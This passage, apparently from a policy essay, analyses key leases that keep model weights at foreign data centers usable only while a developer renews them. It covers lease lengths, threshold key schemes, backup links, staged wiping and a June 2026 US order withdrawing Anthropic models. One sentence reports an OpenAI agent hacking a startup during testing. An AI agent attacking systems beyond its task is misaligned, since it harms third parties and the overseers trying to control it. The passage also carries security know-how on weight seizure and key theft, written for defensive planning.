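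Technical limits can also set the offline period. Kubernetes clusters on Azure Local can stay offline for up to 30 days because their certificates last 30 days, and Microsoft warns that a cluster may stop working after that.

Azure Arc, Microsoft's service for managing customers' own servers through Azure, treats a server as disconnected after 15 minutes without a heartbeat, but the server's identity expires only after 45 to 90 days. A developer could use a similar gap on a shorter scale. With a six-hour lease, an alert after 15 minutes without a heartbeat would give its staff several hours to call the site or try another link before the lease expired.

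NVIDIA's licences for virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share one chip, are closer in length to a key lease. They last one day by default, and Windows administrators can choose anything from 10 minutes to 7 days, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. If a virtual machine still has no licence 20 minutes after it starts, the software limits graphics to 15 frames per second and slows general computing. After 24 hours, the limit drops to 3 frames per second and programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, stop working.

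An enclave could also slow down before its lease lapses. After two hours without a renewal, it might answer at a tenth of its usual speed until the link returned or the lease ran out. A captor would get much less use from the model, while an honest site would keep a limited service for urgent work. The weights would still be in memory for the full lease, so the slowdown would reduce only the part of v that comes from using the model.

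| System | Usual length | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Cheriton's file leases | 10 to 30 seconds | The workstation checks with the server before its next read |
| Kerberos tickets on Windows | 10 hours, renewable for up to 7 days | The user needs a new ticket to open new connections |
| NVIDIA's virtual GPU licences | 1 day | The virtual machine needs a new licence |
| Let's Encrypt's short-lived certificates | 160 hours | Browsers stop accepting the certificate |
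| Other web certificates | Up to 200 days, falling to 47 in 2029 | Browsers stop accepting the certificate |
| Azure Local | 30 days offline | Existing virtual machines run on, but the customer can't add more |

None of these systems destroys the customer's working copy when a term expires. File servers had the shortest terms, but they were usually close to their users, and expiry did almost no harm. With a key lease of a few hours, the term is also short, but the server is distant and the penalty for expiry is severe, so a developer can't justify that length by citing common practice elsewhere.

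### Minutes, hours, days and weeks

A lease of minutes makes sense when the developer fears an armed takeover more than lost service. If captors cut the link, the model stops before they can do much with it. The lease also stops attacks on a running enclave if they take an hour or more. But the site with frequent short outages would lose its model in nearly every outage, about 3.5 times a year with a 15-minute lease. If captors leave the link alone, even a very short lease won't stop them from using the model during the hours before the developer notices them.

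A lease of a few hours lets the site keep running through a change of network route and many cloud failures, and gives engineers time to respond to an alert. Someone who seizes the site could use the model for up to a few hours before the lease expires. The illustrative figures support this length, and it is probably the best starting point for a valuable model on a well-connected site. However, it is too short to keep the service running through a national shutdown.

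A lease of several days would survive most shutdowns and give a small team time to fix a fault over a weekend. It is weak against a sudden seizure but can work well in a slower dispute, because a lease protects against any takeover the developer foresees at least one lease length in advance. Suppose a government announces on the first of the month that it will take over a data center on the fifteenth. If the developer refuses all renewals from that day, a seven-day lease will lapse by the eighth, even if the host stops the refusals from arriving.

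A lease of several weeks lets the developer stop a customer from running the model long after a contract ends, or shut down a copy its own staff have forgotten. The developer would rarely have to worry about outages. However, captors would have weeks to use the model and study a running enclave, so a lease this long can enforce a licence but offers little protection against seizure.

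## Backup renewal paths and who controls them

A developer can keep its leases short and still get through long outages if it has backup ways to renew them. But anyone who can renew a lease can also keep a seized site running, so choosing a backup means deciding whom to trust with that power.

### Key services in several countries

The simplest backup is a second key service in another country. If the enclave accepts a grant from either service, a failure at one doesn't end any leases. But each service can then renew leases alone, and so can anyone who steals its signing key or coerces its staff. The government where the backup runs could also order it to keep renewing, which would matter if that government sided with the host country in a dispute.

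The backup might also lose contact with home and miss a revocation. The developer can limit this risk by giving the backup its own lease, so that it stops granting leases 24 hours after its last contact with home. If site leases last six hours, a revoked site could then run for at most 30 hours after that contact. Cable cuts would not affect a key service inside the host facility, but the developer would no longer be able to refuse renewals remotely.

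Spreading the services across countries does little to protect a site from the developer's own government, because an order to the company covers every service it runs.

### Requiring several services to agree

In a *threshold scheme*, the developer sets up n services, and at least k of them must approve a lease before it can start or continue. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, an enclave keeps running only while it holds valid leases from at least two of the three services.

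The same rule can protect the weight key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer picks a random slope, here 17, and defines a line:

$$f(x) = 42 + 17x \pmod{97}$$

The three services receive the shares f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. Any two shares determine the line. From 59 and 93, the slope is (93 − 59)/2 = 17, so the key is 59 − 17 = 42. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through that share exists for every possible key from 0 to 96. A real system would replace 97 with a prime hundreds of bits long. Each service encrypts its share for the enclave, which combines two shares in protected memory, so no service has to hold the whole key.

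Renewals need only signatures, but the enclave has to combine the expiry times correctly. Suppose two of three services must approve, and their latest grants expire at 18:45, 20:00 and 23:45. The deadline is 20:00, because two grants are valid until then. If the enclave used 23:45 instead, a single service could keep it running indefinitely. In general, when k services must approve, the deadline is the k-th latest expiry time.

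If each service is out of reach 1% of the time, independently of the others, the options compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who can renew | Who can block renewal | Time without enough services |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service | That service | That service | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | Any one | All three together | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | All three together | Any one | 3% |

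The 2-of-3 scheme is much more reliable than a single service, and one stolen signing key isn't enough to keep a seized site running. The scheme doesn't help a site that has lost every international link, because all three services become unreachable.

If the developer runs all three services, it still has full control. It could instead run one, let the host country run another and give the last to an independent trustee. The developer would then need the trustee's support to shut down the site, and the host would need it to keep the site running. Persuading the trustee takes time, however. If the developer notices a seizure three hours after it happens and needs two more hours to convince the trustee, a model on a six-hour lease could run for 11 hours after the seizure instead of 9.

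A developer that wants a veto can require its own approval plus that of one of the other two. The other two could then block a renewal if both refused, but they could not approve one without the developer.

### Satellite and other separate links

A satellite company that carries signed renewal messages can deliver or block them but can't forge them, so a satellite link gives nobody new power to renew a lease. The same is true of a land route through a neighboring country.

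The backup link can run on little bandwidth. If 12,500 enclaves each sent 50 kilobytes once an hour, they would need about 1.4 megabits per second in total. If they signed most heartbeats with their own identity keys, and each heartbeat was about 1 kilobyte, they would need about 28 kilobits per second. A high-orbit satellite adds roughly half a second to each round trip, which would hardly matter for a six-hour lease.

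A satellite link protects against cable breaks better than against interference by the host government, which can refuse to license the terminal, jam it or disconnect it. For accidental outages, though, it is probably the best backup, and the developer should set it up before adding any route that gives someone else the power to renew leases.

### Emergency renewals prepared in advance

A developer could give each enclave a sealed 48-hour lease extension for emergencies. If the enclave could open it whenever it lost contact with the developer, anyone who seized the hardware could turn a six-hour lease into a 54-hour one just by cutting the network cable. Someone outside the enclave therefore has to declare the emergency, which gives that person the power to renew the lease for up to 48 hours.

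The home key service could also declare an emergency itself, by a one-way radio or satellite broadcast. The message might allow a site to run until 18:00 on a certain date. The enclave can't trust the host's clock, but it can work out the time by adding the time elapsed on its protected counter to the home service's time in its last grant, so the host would gain nothing by delaying the message. But the developer would receive no new attestation, so it would be extending the lease of an enclave it hadn't checked since the link failed.

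In the cost model, which uses invented figures, adding a 48-hour extension to a six-hour lease would save about $560,000 a year at the site with rare outages that last 48 hours on average. If captors obtained the extension in every seizure, it would cost $4.8 million a year. On these figures, the extension is worthwhile only if captors would obtain it in fewer than about 12% of seizures.

### Extensions by staff

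Some developers might prefer to let staff extend a lease by hand, with a code or a hardware token. If the staff are at the site, armed captors can probably make them do it. Requiring two people helps only if one of them is somewhere the captors can't reach.

A *duress code* would trigger a wipe while appearing to extend the lease. This protects the weights but may endanger the person who enters the code, because captors will notice when the model stops. Local staff are safer if they cannot extend a lease and everyone knows it.

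Staff in another country could approve an extension by phone, after confirming the caller's identity and the condition of the site. They would have to assume that the caller might be a captor imitating a colleague's voice, or a real colleague being coerced. A manual extension should therefore be short, work only once per outage and require approval from someone outside the host country.

### Stopping in stages

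An enclave can shut down in stages. It might reject new sessions after two hours without a renewal, stop serving at six hours and then wipe its secrets.

| Stage | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new sessions | Current users can finish urgent work | A captor may already have a session open |
| Stop serving | Nobody can use the model, but it can resume quickly | The weights remain in memory |
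| Wipe | An attacker can no longer take the weights from memory | The site has to reload the model after the link returns |

At the site where outages average two hours, about 37% would last long enough to trigger the first stage. With four outages a year, the site would turn new users away about 1.5 times a year and stop completely about once in five years. Sessions also need a maximum length; otherwise a captor could open many of them before cutting the link.

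A long gap between stopping and wiping is harder to justify. Suppose an enclave stops serving at six hours but doesn't wipe the weights until 12 hours. If the link returns at eight hours, the enclave avoids a reload that would probably take minutes. In a seizure, the same delay gives the captor six more hours to attack hardware that still holds the weights. An enclave with valuable weights should wipe them as soon as it has stopped serving and saved any customer work in encrypted form.

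### The June 2026 withdrawal order

All of these backups are designed for a developer that wants to renew. But the developer can also shut down a model in another country by not renewing the lease, and a government with power over the developer can order it to do so.

The US government used a similar power on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and Mythos went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to either one, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

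An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that another company claimed to have bypassed a model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

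Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On 26 June the government allowed selected organizations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The withdrawal lasted more than two weeks, so if a similar order had stopped lease renewals, even a seven-day lease would have lapsed.

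*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its practical effect as a global kill switch. The order's legal basis is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received the model's technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection.

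The government would have a stronger case against weights hosted abroad. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Section 734.19 of the US export regulations also requires an exporter who knows that a decryption key will release controlled technology to get the same authorization to send the key as to send the technology. A first grant contains such a key, but a renewal contains only a new expiry time, so its legal status is less clear.

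### Whether the order affected copies abroad

The order stopped service from at least one location outside the United States. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had launched Fable 5 on its Bedrock service from Virginia and Stockholm. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions."

It is less certain that a copy of the weights was in Sweden. Cloud companies can send requests from one region to machines in another, and Amazon did not say where it stored the weights. Its notice was about access and did not mention deleting anything. After service resumed, Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) listed the model as active in three US regions, Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm.

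Anthropic did not need a key lease to cut off access, because the American cloud company did so when asked. A foreign operator might have refused, especially if its own government wanted the model to keep running. A lease would let the US government also stop a model at sites run by foreign operators, because the model would stop when the lease expired even if the operator did nothing.

The operator might not know why renewals stopped. The Commerce Department sends this kind of licence requirement to a company confidentially, and the developer might not be able to disclose it.

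Washington has kept its influence over releases since June. On the day of the partial Mythos release, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In August the administration reportedly finalized a framework for advanced models, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls voluntary "in name only." The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …* whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. While the rules are unpublished, a host country can't easily judge its risk of losing a leased model.

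Some lawmakers want more explicit powers. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent hacked a startup during testing.

### Objections from host countries and customers

Host countries object first to depending on another country. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that computing on French soil might give France some leverage in negotiations, but would not stop Washington from shutting off an American service. The council cites earlier cases, including Adobe's 2019 decision to cut off customers in Venezuela and a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. A key lease would confirm the council's point, since an instruction from abroad could still stop machines located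 in France and run by French staff on French electricity.

The dependence is greatest where there are few alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud regions, 30 of which had GPUs. Many governments must therefore choose between renting a foreign service and running a smaller model on ordinary servers.

If a hospital or a tax office builds its work around a leased model, a lapse can interrupt services for people who have no part in the dispute. The June order left Anthropic's other models running, so customers could switch to an older one. A leased site could prepare for a lapse by keeping a less valuable model under a longer lease, or an open-weight model with no lease. Customers would have to test their systems on the fallback beforehand.

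The terms are also unequal. A developer that sets leases by the risk of seizure would give some countries leases of days and others leases of minutes, and a government with a short lease would understand that the developer considered it a higher risk. The host can cut the power, but this only deprives its own users of the model, because the developer still has the weights at home.

Some customers may leave. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the June withdrawal added to existing European efforts to use less American technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai must have built the model well before the order, so the timing is better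 evidence of its marketing than of customers' choices. But open-weight models are a real alternative, because a customer who has downloaded one doesn't need anyone to renew it. The UAE's K2-Think model is built on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba.

### The developers' reply

Developers can argue that, without a lease, some countries wouldn't get the weights at all. A company that fears theft or seizure can keep its best model at home and serve foreign users over the network. Those users would get slower responses, and their country would have even less protection from a withdrawal order. A lease at least keeps the model running through short cable cuts and lets customers process their data locally.

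This reply is persuasive for a site where the developer would otherwise refuse to send its weights, but weaker for a country the developer already trusts. Amazon offered Fable 5 from Stockholm without announcing any lease, so a Swedish customer later asked to accept one could reasonably see it as a loss.

The reply also justifies a lease only for the dangers that made the developer hesitate. A host that accepts a lease because soldiers might seize the building hasn't agreed to let the developer stop the model over a price increase, or to let the US government use the lease in a tariff dispute. The technology works the same way whatever the reason for refusing a renewal, so any limits have to come from the contract and the choice of who runs the key services.

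### Time-limited licences for AI chips

Governments and chip makers have had a similar argument about hardware. Under *offline licensing*, an AI chip would work only while it held a valid, cryptographically signed licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that governments might use such licences when the risks were high or when they trusted the chip's owner less.

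O'Gara and colleagues also make a version of the developers' reply. If officials could locate chips and deactivate smuggled ones, they might not need to ban sales to countries that smugglers pass through, and companies could sell to more customers. But O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments might need extremely high confidence in the controls before relaxing existing restrictions.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected building kill switches into chips in an August 2025 company blog post, arguing that they would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and warned that it would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software that owners control, such as tools for finding or wiping a lost phone.

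Supporters of chip controls can reply that location checks don't require a kill switch. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification for exported chips and a study of further measures. NVIDIA's own virtual GPU licences also have time limits, and some programs eventually stop running if the customer doesn't renew. Reber could answer that customers know about those licences when they buy the software, and that NVIDIA can fix a software flaw more easily than one in millions of chips.

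Most of Reber's objections apply less strongly to a key lease. An expired chip licence would stop everything on the chip, including other companies' models, while an expired key lease stops one model and leaves the hardware free for another. The customer has bought the chip, but the developer still owns the weights. The lease also runs in software that the developer can replace.

Hackers are still a danger. Someone who stole the home service's signing key and controlled its network connection could send a signed refusal to every enclave, wiping the model at all the developer's sites. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, the enclaves could ignore a refusal unless two services had signed it, so one stolen key would not be enough. The developer would also need two working services to order an early stop, though a lease would still expire without them.

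### Contract terms that limit refusals

A contract could require the developer to give notice before refusing to renew a lease. For example, it might require 90 days' notice in a commercial dispute but allow immediate refusal after a seizure or theft. With a six-hour lease, the host would have to trust the developer to honor the 90 days, because the software guarantees at most six hours. A court could award compensation later, but it probably couldn't act before the model stopped.

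If the host wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on trust, it has to ask for a longer lease. A developer might agree to this for an older model, whose theft would do less harm.

The contract could also list the permitted grounds for refusal and require the developer to publish which one it used. This would make it harder to disguise a price dispute as a security problem. It would work less well for government orders. Anthropic announced the June order on the day it arrived, but said the letter hadn't specified the security concern, so it could give only its own understanding of the reasons. In a future case, a secrecy requirement might prevent a developer from disclosing even that.

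An independent trustee would make the listed grounds more binding. In the 2-of-3 arrangement with the host country, the trustee could keep renewing during a price dispute and refuse after an armed takeover. The parties would have to agree in advance on what evidence the trustee needs, how quickly it must decide and what happens if it can't be reached. Gomes proposes an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Both sides might accept such a body more readily than a trustee from either country, but it doesn't exist yet.

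Even a trustee abroad might have to obey US government orders. The June letter covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. A trustee in Switzerland that kept an American model running in violation of such an order could face US penalties, and so could the developer, for setting up the arrangement. Most developers would probably insist on a clause that lets them obey the law in their home country.

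The host should accept obligations too. It could promise to keep a renewal route open during a national shutdown, not interfere with the satellite terminal, and let the trustee's inspectors visit the site. In return, the developer could promise refunds after a wrongful refusal to renew and pay for a tested fallback model at the site. Collecting a refund might take years of litigation, but the fallback would be available on the day the lease lapsed.
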